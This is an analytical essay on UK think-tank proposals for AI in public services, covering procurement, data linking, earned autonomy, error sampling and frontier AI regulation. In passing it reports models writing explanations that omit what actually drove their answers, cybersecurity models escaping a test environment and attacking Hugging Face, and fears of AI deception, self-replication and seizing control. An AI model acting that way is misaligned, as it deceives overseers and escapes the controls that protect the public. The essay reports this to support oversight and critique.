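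This method also wouldn't work for everything in the report. It suits eligibility checks, but a hospital can't forecast demand for beds from yes-or-no answers.

### The National Data Library and digital identity

The government's main project in this area is the National Data Library, which is meant to give officials, researchers and companies easier access to linked public data. Labour promised it in its 2024 manifesto. The Tony Blair Institute traces the idea to a "British Library for Data" proposed by Onward, another think tank.

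TBI published its own plan for the library in February 2025. It recommends leaving data where departments already hold them, linking them securely and eventually using consistent personal identifiers across services. These ideas fit the 2024 report, but nothing confirms that Iosad wrote them. The joint publisher, The Entrepreneurs Network, names only its own researcher, Anastasia Bektimirova, in its article *Building Britain’s National Data Library* and refers to unnamed co-authors from TBI.

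The library is still at an early stage, so departments that want linked data for an AI tool can't yet rely on it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a year of preparation in 2025, with more than 200 organisations consulted, five trial projects and a £650,000 contract to design the library's architecture. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a January progress update, discusses the library's remit and how to deliver it.

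The 2024 report that Iosad co-signed is fairly cautious on digital identity. It calls for identity systems that protect privacy and proposes extending One Login, the government's single username and password for public services. People could use it to choose how departments contact them, nominate one bank account for payments, decide how actively the government should offer them services and volunteer to test new ones. The report doesn't propose a compulsory identity card.

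### Buying results and allowing some failures

The British public sector spends more than £300 billion a year on purchases. The authors complain that the process is slow and favours large suppliers, which can afford specialist bid writers. It also pushes departments towards big upfront commitments, so they hesitate to change course when a contract goes badly.

They want departments to specify the outcome they need and let companies suggest how to achieve it. A department might ask for benefit decisions in half the time, instead of listing the features of a case-management system as in a traditional tender. More companies could then compete, including some with methods that officials hadn't considered. But choosing the outcome is difficult. A supplier paid more for faster decisions has little reason to care whether they are right, so the contract would also need to measure errors and successful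 appeals.

Iosad and his co-authors would judge bids by the "best affordable solution", which presumably means choosing the best product within a budget rather than the cheapest one that meets the minimum. They also expect that companies will use AI to write their bids and that buyers will then learn very little from well-written forms, so they want departments to give more weight to demonstrations and past results.

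The most important change Iosad and his co-authors propose is for the Treasury to fund groups of projects as a portfolio, with the National Audit Office accepting a certain failure rate. At present, each project needs its own business case, and officials have good reason to avoid any project that might embarrass them. Suppose a department spends £2 million on each of ten tools. If seven fail and the other three save £10 million each, the department has spent £20 million to save £30 million, even though most of its projects failed.

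This is sensible for small experiments, as long as the department stops the failures early. It gives less protection against a single large project that keeps missing its targets. Ministers can also only ask the auditors to change their approach, because the auditors are independent of government. Another proposal is a quicker approval process for projects whose applicants promise roughly tenfold improvements, but this would give every applicant a reason to make that promise.

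Finally, an Advanced Procurement Agency would buy risky new products for trials in public services. AISI, the government body that tests advanced AI models, would help design different purchasing rules for different levels of risk. The report doesn't give a budget for the agency or explain who would take over a product after a successful trial. The second omission is serious because pilots that never spread are one of the problems the report is meant to solve.

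### A shared AI service for councils

Councils have most of the same problems and less power to deal with them. In the Tony Blair Institute's local-government paper, Large, Britton and Iosad report that digital and data staff make up 2 per cent of the council workforce, half the public-sector benchmark. A few companies dominate the market for social-care record systems. They charge councils extra for access to their data, and councils typically keep each system for ten years because switching is expensive.

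The authors propose a Devolved AI Service that councils would own together. It would write common standards, build tools that several councils could use, help them buy from private companies and train their staff. Councils that lent it employees would get the first chance to try new tools. Together, councils could also press suppliers to open their systems. If persuasion fails, the authors suggest compensating the companies, changing the law or funding competitors.

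Central government would pay to start the service, perhaps inside the Government Digital Service (GDS). Later, council subscriptions and sales of tools and expertise abroad would fund it. The proposal doesn't include a subscription price or an estimate of foreign income. Depending on either source would be risky, because councils are short of money and the service has nothing to export yet. The service would also have conflicting roles, since it would build some tools itself while evaluating other people's and helping councils choose.

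In *Do we need yet another body to help local government*, Webb, Jeffares and Cooner of the University of Birmingham question the need for a shared service when councils are already testing AI and learning from each other. They accept that it might reduce duplication and provide common safeguards, but ask whether it is necessary "to impose another central regulator on Local Government". Councils would own the service and could leave it, so "regulator" is a poor description, but the service might become one if its standards turned into conditions for government funding.

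Their criticism of the evidence is stronger. The TBI paper cites a 63 per cent cut in administrative time from Magic Notes, Beam's note-taking tool for social workers. Webb and colleagues argue that without outside evaluation, such claims are little more than marketing. The paper nevertheless uses the company's evidence to call its own assumption of a 50 per cent cut "conservative", then uses that assumption to conclude that AI could clear 227,000 waiting care assessments within a month. Councils would benefit more from an independent trial here than from another tool.

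Others agree with the diagnosis but prefer a different body. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, has called for a Local Government Centre for Digital Technology, so the idea is harder to dismiss as an imposition from outside. Machirori, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, thinks councils can't change the market alone. In *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government*, Machirori argues for a national taskforce on purchasing that would study dominant suppliers, develop contract templates and advise poorer councils. This taskforce would avoid the conflict between building tools and judging them, but it wouldn't supply engineers.

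Iosad made the proposal with two co-authors in the TBI paper. In his own article for councillors, he praises councils for sharing what they learn and says they haven't yet achieved scale, but he doesn't mention the Devolved AI Service.

In March 2026 the housing and local government ministry introduced a smaller alternative, a team called Local AI. MHCLG Digital's *Introducing Local AI* (2026) says the team will build reusable tools, help councils navigate the market and improve their data. Its first projects include a transcription tool and work on temporary accommodation. Councils can influence the team's plans but don't own it, and the announcement doesn't mention collective bargaining with suppliers. *AI in local government* (2026), an April review of 101 case studies, found that many councils still consider themselves at a fairly early stage.

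### What the government did

After the July 2024 election, Labour at first moved digital teams in the opposite direction, from Number 10 and the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as Tech Monitor reported. In January 2025 it merged several of them, including i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office, into an enlarged GDS. This joined up the teams, as Iosad and his co-authors had wanted, but left them in an ordinary department, without the prime minister's direct authority.

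Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and government adviser, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also from January 2025, which included the National Data Library. The government later created an AI Exemplars Programme, which resembles the 2024 report's "AI exemplar" departments mainly in name. Its examples are individual services, such as medical diagnosis and personalised learning, whereas the authors wanted whole departments to change how they worked.

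The Treasury took on part of the role they had proposed. In August 2024 its chief secretary commissioned a review of digital spending, which the government published the following March, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But responsibility for digital reform stayed with DSIT. In January 2026 the government announced a chief AI officer. The 2024 report had asked for a senior AI lead in every public body.

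The closest match to AI Mission Control came in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, created an AI Taskforce. It sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and leads on AI adoption across the public sector. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*). The AI minister also leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. In August the government chose a senior civil servant, Ollie Ilott, to run it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). The taskforce therefore has access to the prime minister, but it has no single boss like the chief executive in the TBI plan, and its wider remit includes economic growth.

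It is unclear whether the government took these ideas from Iosad and his co-authors. The 2024 report thanks Clifford and Vallance for reviewing it, so they knew the proposals well, but that doesn't show that they acted on them. The government also names the Covid-era Vaccines Taskforce as a model for its AI unit. The clearest evidence that it paid attention to TBI's work concerns the National Data Library. The government lists TBI among the organisations whose reports it considered, along with the Open Data Institute, the Wellcome Trust and others. But Labour had promised the library months before TBI published its plan.

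### Who gains from the advice

Faculty would probably benefit if the government followed the 2024 report's advice, because the authors want private AI companies to help with most of the new tools. The report discloses Faculty's involvement on its cover and in its foreword, so readers can take it into account.

Evidence that nobody else can check is harder to allow for. Several footnotes read only "Source: Faculty". One supports the claim that researchers at the company Verian could review 20 interview transcripts a day with AI, up from three. The authors then apply that gain to public consultations and estimate that government could save £65.8 million a year. Another supports the 90 per cent gain at the National Crime Agency, which the report describes as a rise in productivity in one place and a cut in processing time in another. A 90 per cent cut in processing time would let the same staff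 handle ten times as many cases. A reader can't tell which description is right without Faculty's data.

TBI has a separate conflict of interest. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, has given it large donations, and Oracle sells cloud computing and databases to governments. The 2024 report does not single out Oracle, which it names as one of four possible cloud suppliers, but any large expansion of government AI would create business for all four. TBI says it is intellectually independent of its donors.

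These interests came closer to spending decisions in February 2026, when the Treasury set up a panel to advise on AI in the public sector. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reports that the first meeting included representatives of IBM, Faculty and TBI. Faculty sent Paul Maltby, whom the 2024 report lists as a contributor. Iosad isn't among the people named. The panel was to examine individual AI programmes, recommend improvements and feed into the next spending review. The chief secretary, James Murray, said its members would give the government "hard truths" and advise it where to prioritise investment.

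Campaigners objected to the Treasury consulting TBI. Murray had a reasonable case for asking people who have built these systems, since officials may not know why a pilot failed to spread. But a supplier is a poor judge of whether a department needs AI at all, and Dunton's account mentions no rule requiring members to stand aside when a decision affects their own business. The Treasury could have reduced the problem by publishing the panel's advice and its members' interests, and by asking people with nothing to sell to review the same programmes.

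## What safeguards and regulation does he support?

Once a department has bought an AI tool, it has to decide how much the tool may do without an official. Iosad has written much more about such decisions than about how the state should regulate the companies that build AI. The reports he co-signed propose detailed controls on the government's own use of AI but include only a few sentences on regulating developers. Other people wrote most of what TBI has published on that subject.

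### Earned autonomy

In the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 report, Iosad, Railton and Westgarth propose that an AI system should gain independence separately for each job. It would start each new job at the lowest of three levels and move up only after proving accurate at that job, so a good record on passport renewals wouldn't qualify it to decide asylum claims.

The system starts as a "shadow". It learns from past decisions and artificially generated data, then decides live cases and explains its answers, while other models check them for mistakes and bias. An official decides the same cases and corrects the system's errors, so this stage saves little time. If the system proves accurate, it becomes a "helper" that suggests decisions. The official reads a summary with an explanation, then approves each decision or flags it for further review. Some cases go to full manual review automatically.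 Finally, the system becomes a "co-worker" that decides most cases alone, and officials review a random 10 per cent.

The order is sensible, because a shadow system's mistakes harm nobody as long as officials make up their own minds. However, under the proposal, officials can consult the system's suggestion before deciding. An official in a hurry may adopt it, and the department would then count the agreement as evidence of accuracy. A stricter trial would hide the suggestion until the official had recorded a decision. Even then, the department would learn only how often the system agrees with its staff, whose past decisions were used to train it. To find out how often the system is right, the department would need a set of cases that experienced officials had decided with plenty of time.

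The report leaves the required level of accuracy to ALPHA, the AI Mission Control team that would write the guidance and test it on 75 heavily used services. It also doesn't explain how a system would lose its autonomy. When Parliament changes the eligibility rules or a supplier updates the model, past accuracy is a poor guide to the next decision, so the system ought to return to shadow mode for a while.

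### What a 10 per cent sample catches

Suppose an AI co-worker makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, wrong. If officials review 10,000 of the decisions, they can expect to find about 200 of the errors. If the reviewers are reliable, the department's estimate of the error rate will usually fall between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. But the other 1,800 or so wrong decisions stand unless an appeal or some other check catches them. Appeals mostly correct errors that leave claimants with too little, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received.

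A random sample is also bad at finding bias against small groups. If 100 of the applicants have a rare disability and the system gets ten of their cases wrong, the sample would include about ten of the 100 and would have roughly a one in three chance of containing none of the errors. The department could reduce this problem by reviewing more refusals than approvals, and many more cases from groups that the system might treat badly.

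Software errors can be easier to find and correct than human ones because software often repeats the same mistake, whereas human errors are more scattered. If the 200 errors show that the system misreads one type of medical certificate, officials can search the other 90,000 decisions for that certificate and correct many of the mistakes. They can do this only if the department has recorded what evidence the system used in each case.

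The authors want the 10 per cent review to double as training for new civil servants. This would help the recruits, who might otherwise see few ordinary cases, but it would also give the least experienced staff the job of finding the system's mistakes. If they missed half of them, the department would record an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent.

The harm can be large when nobody catches the errors in time. *Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that an automated system in Michigan falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud. Earned autonomy might well have prevented this, because officials would first have decided the same cases independently and would probably have noticed errors on that scale before the state accused anyone.

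Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright would stop before the last stage. In *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, they cite an estimate that British central government handles a billion small transactions a year, of which about 120 million are complex but repetitive and highly automatable. They welcome faster processing, but they want AI to help public servants do better work "rather than automating entire decision-making processes". At an error rate of 2 per cent, 120 million transactions would produce 2.4 million errors a year. That is an argument against automation only if officials make fewer errors, so the 2024 report would be stronger if it required departments to measure their staff's error rate as well as the machine's.

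### Officials who just agree

At the helper stage, the public's protection depends on officials noticing when the system is wrong, and Régis and colleagues warn that they may not. They report that in 95 per cent of cases Spanish police followed the score from a system that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, which they treat as a sign of overreliance. The figure alone can't show that, because police who checked every case carefully would also follow the score 95 per cent of the time if it were right that often. Overreliance depends on how often they follow a wrong score. A department could measure this by adding test cases with known errors to its officials' queues and counting how many they catch.

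The helper's design makes careful checking harder because the official reads the system's summary instead of the whole file. If the system missed a doctor's letter, the summary will probably leave it out too, and the decision will look sound. The design includes a second model to check the explanation, but a model with similar training may make the same mistake. Officials also have little incentive to open the full file, because this stage is meant to save time and an official who reads everything will look slow.

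### PEARS

For members of the public, Iosad and his co-authors propose five principles with the acronym PEARS. The principles would cover the "digital public assistant", a tool that would handle each citizen's dealings with the government, and services that the government offers before anyone applies.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Predictability | People know the next steps and likely outcome in advance, and can see their data before a service receives it |
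| Explainability | People can get an immediate explanation of any decision, including an approval |
| Accountability | A named official answers for every decision, automated or not |
| Reversibility | People and officials can undo decisions, and anyone can opt out of automated ones |
| Sensitivity | The system serves people in unusual or difficult circumstances as well as it serves the majority |

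Of their principles, the authors are most optimistic about explainability. They write that AI models can already explain, in plain language, the factors behind an automated decision. A language model can write a convincing explanation, but it may not describe what actually produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to exam-style questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These models are now old, and exam questions differ from benefit claims. Still, a claimant could receive a clear letter attributing a decision to their income when the real cause was a misread form, and would then appeal on the wrong point.

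For simple eligibility checks, it is safer to have ordinary software apply the written rules and record which one the applicant failed, and to use the language model only to put that record into plain English. When a decision needs judgement, officials can test the explanation by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If the result stays the same, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

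The other principles also need more detail. The named official responsible for an AI co-worker would answer for tens of thousands of decisions they had never seen. That responsibility is meaningful only if the official can switch the system off and has enough staff to reopen cases. Reversibility has limits because a department can pay a wrongly refused benefit months later but can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

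Under the 2024 report's plan, people would have the right to opt out of AI, but their cases would have "a different standard of waiting times", presumably longer ones. Somebody who needs money this month can't really refuse on those terms. Régis and colleagues describe a better arrangement in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a person can object to an automated decision and have a human reconsider it without any procedural disadvantage.

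People also need to know that AI was involved before they can object. The authors propose a register of the government's AI systems, but only briefly, in a recommendation about stopping spending controls from delaying AI tools. They don't require the government to publish it, whereas Canada's registers are public and list each system's purpose, data sources and known limitations.

### What Iosad has signed about AI companies

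Searches for Iosad's name found no statement of his own on AISI, the regulation of frontier models or catastrophic risk from AI. The only evidence of his views on regulating developers therefore comes from texts he co-wrote or contributed to.

The 2024 report deals with AI companies mainly as suppliers. It proposes that AISI help tier purchasing rules by risk, but it doesn't define the tiers. For example, a tool that transcribes meetings might need only basic security checks, while one that recommends refusing a benefit might need a long trial. Purchasing rules can influence companies that want government contracts, but they don't constrain a developer that builds a dangerous model and never bids for a contract.

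AISI is also an odd choice for some of this work. It specialises in what advanced models can do in general, such as finding security flaws. Whether a benefits tool treats disabled applicants fairly depends on the department's data, how staff use the tool and the benefit's rules. AISI could advise on the underlying model, but the department would still have to test the finished service.

The closest thing to a regulatory position under Iosad's name is a short passage in the Tony Blair Institute's 2026 sovereignty paper. The paper warns that overly strict rules can slow innovation and deter investment, while weak oversight undermines trust and leaves systems open to misuse. It adds that countries whose rules differ sharply from those of the major AI powers may find it harder to get frontier models. It also mentions concerns about chemical and biological threats but doesn't propose specific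 rules for developers to address them.

Almost anyone could agree with the first two points, because the paper gives no test for when a rule is too strict. The third has clearer consequences, since a government that depends on American models would have a reason to keep its rules close to US rules, even if its voters wanted stricter ones. That is in tension with the paper's definition of sovereignty as freedom of choice.

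### From a safety laboratory to a narrow bill

TBI's own proposals for regulating developers are more specific, and its tone has changed. In June 2023, Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague (2023) called in *A New National Purpose* for a national laboratory named Sentinel to test advanced models and research ways to control them. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), including Westgarth, wrote the paper and list Iosad as one of seven contributors. The credit doesn't show which passages he worked on or whether he agreed with the rest.

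In that report, Blair and Hague took catastrophic risk seriously. They listed the possibility that AI systems smarter than humans might seize "ultimate control", and suggested that Sentinel could help coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Companies might have to pass Sentinel's tests before supplying their most capable models to governments. Some of the tests would stay secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Blair and Hague also wanted governments to discuss international bans on certain capabilities, including strategic deception and self-replication, and wanted Britain to create an AI regulator in the medium term. For the public sector, they proposed a database where people could report harm from AI. The 2024 report doesn't recommend such a database, although it would have helped to find the 1,800 errors that sampling misses.

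The government set up AISI later in 2023 and gave it part of the role that Blair and Hague had imagined for Sentinel. In September 2024, while ministers were drafting an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute argued in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) that AISI should become independent by law but shouldn't be a regulator. The think tank reasoned that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and might cooperate less if it could punish them. The paper's co-authors included Jakob Mökander and Keegan McBride, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. Both later wrote the sovereignty paper with Iosad.

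The bill they wanted would have required well-resourced developers to manage and report risks, and exempted small ones at first. It would have built on promises that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models, define which risks were intolerable and explain how they would stay below those limits. Sector regulators would continue to oversee most uses of AI, with more money. At the time, the government had given those regulators £10 million to build their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade.

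The Tony Blair Institute's paper opposed anything more restrictive because the frontier models of 2024 posed only limited cyber, biological and national-security risks. By 2026 that reason no longer held. Anthropic had held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's new cybersecurity models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library for developers, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes. The paper did say that governments should prepare for more capable systems, and on its own logic the case for stricter duties is now much stronger than in 2024.

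The Tony Blair Institute's later statements nonetheless put more weight on the drawbacks of regulation. *Ensuring a Whole of Government Approach to Delivering UK AI Opportunities* argued that some proposed transparency rules would burden developers and make Britain less attractive to investors. In 2026, *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* said that frontier development "will continue regardless of national policy choices". That may be true of any one country's rules, but in 2023 the institute called for countries to act together.

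### AISI and the missing bill

The Carnegie Endowment reports that AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. AISI also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report. Carnegie's comparison of AISI's pre-release tests to crash-testing a car makes AISI sound more powerful than it is. AISI had access to Mythos because Anthropic granted it, whereas a carmaker can't choose which safety authority sees its new model.

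Legislation has moved slowly. In August 2025, a year after TBI's paper, the government was still preparing to consult on a bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The Conservative peer Chris Holmes introduced his own bill in 2023 and was still making the case for it in February 2026 (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor wider risks. Bills from individual members rarely become law (IAPP, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*). The government's language has stayed close to TBI's. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said in April 2026 that safety and security weren't meant "to stifle innovation or speed" (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*).

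### Adoption first or rules first

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, wants Britain to regulate AI more like aviation and medicines. Airlines and drug companies must meet legal safety standards before the public relies on their products. According to MLex, one of the institute's concerns is who would decide what "safe AI" means. If companies choose the tests, they can choose ones their models pass.

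The main argument for moving faster is that delay also harms people. When Iosad and his co-authors wrote the 2024 report, applicants for Personal Independence Payment waited an average of 15 weeks for a decision. An imperfect tool that cut the wait to three weeks might do more good than harm, and a department learns about a tool's faults by using it. Régis and colleagues agree that waiting until every risk is gone would be a mistake, but they want governments to redesign a service before automating it and to start with small projects they can abandon.

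Both camps appeal to public trust. The 2024 report cites a survey in which 84 per cent of Britons wanted public services to be proactive and 93 per cent were happy to share their data for that purpose. The second figure may cover only people who liked the idea, since it is higher than the first. A less encouraging 2025 poll of 3,727 British adults by TBI and Ipsos found that 38 per cent named distrust of AI's answers as the main barrier to using it, the most common answer (Margetts and Mökander, 2025, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). Among people who had never used AI, 56 per cent saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users.

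TBI recommends testing, proportionate regulation, training and a campaign to show people how AI can help them. The campaign may achieve less than the poll suggests, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. People can also choose whether to try a chatbot, whereas a benefit claimant can't go to another provider. Margetts says that enthusiasm for AI depends strongly on whether people trust public institutions to manage and regulate it, which suggests that rules could speed up adoption. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent regulator.

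Earned autonomy would be a good first candidate for binding rules. In the 2024 report it is only guidance, and ALPHA, which would write it, must also push departments towards very large productivity gains. A department told to cut its backlog by 90 per cent would be tempted to give its system more autonomy too early, and ALPHA would have little reason to object. Parliament could require departments to publish the results of the shadow stage before a system decides anyone's benefits, and give an independent body the power to send the system back. Low-risk tools such as meeting transcription wouldn't need to wait for this.
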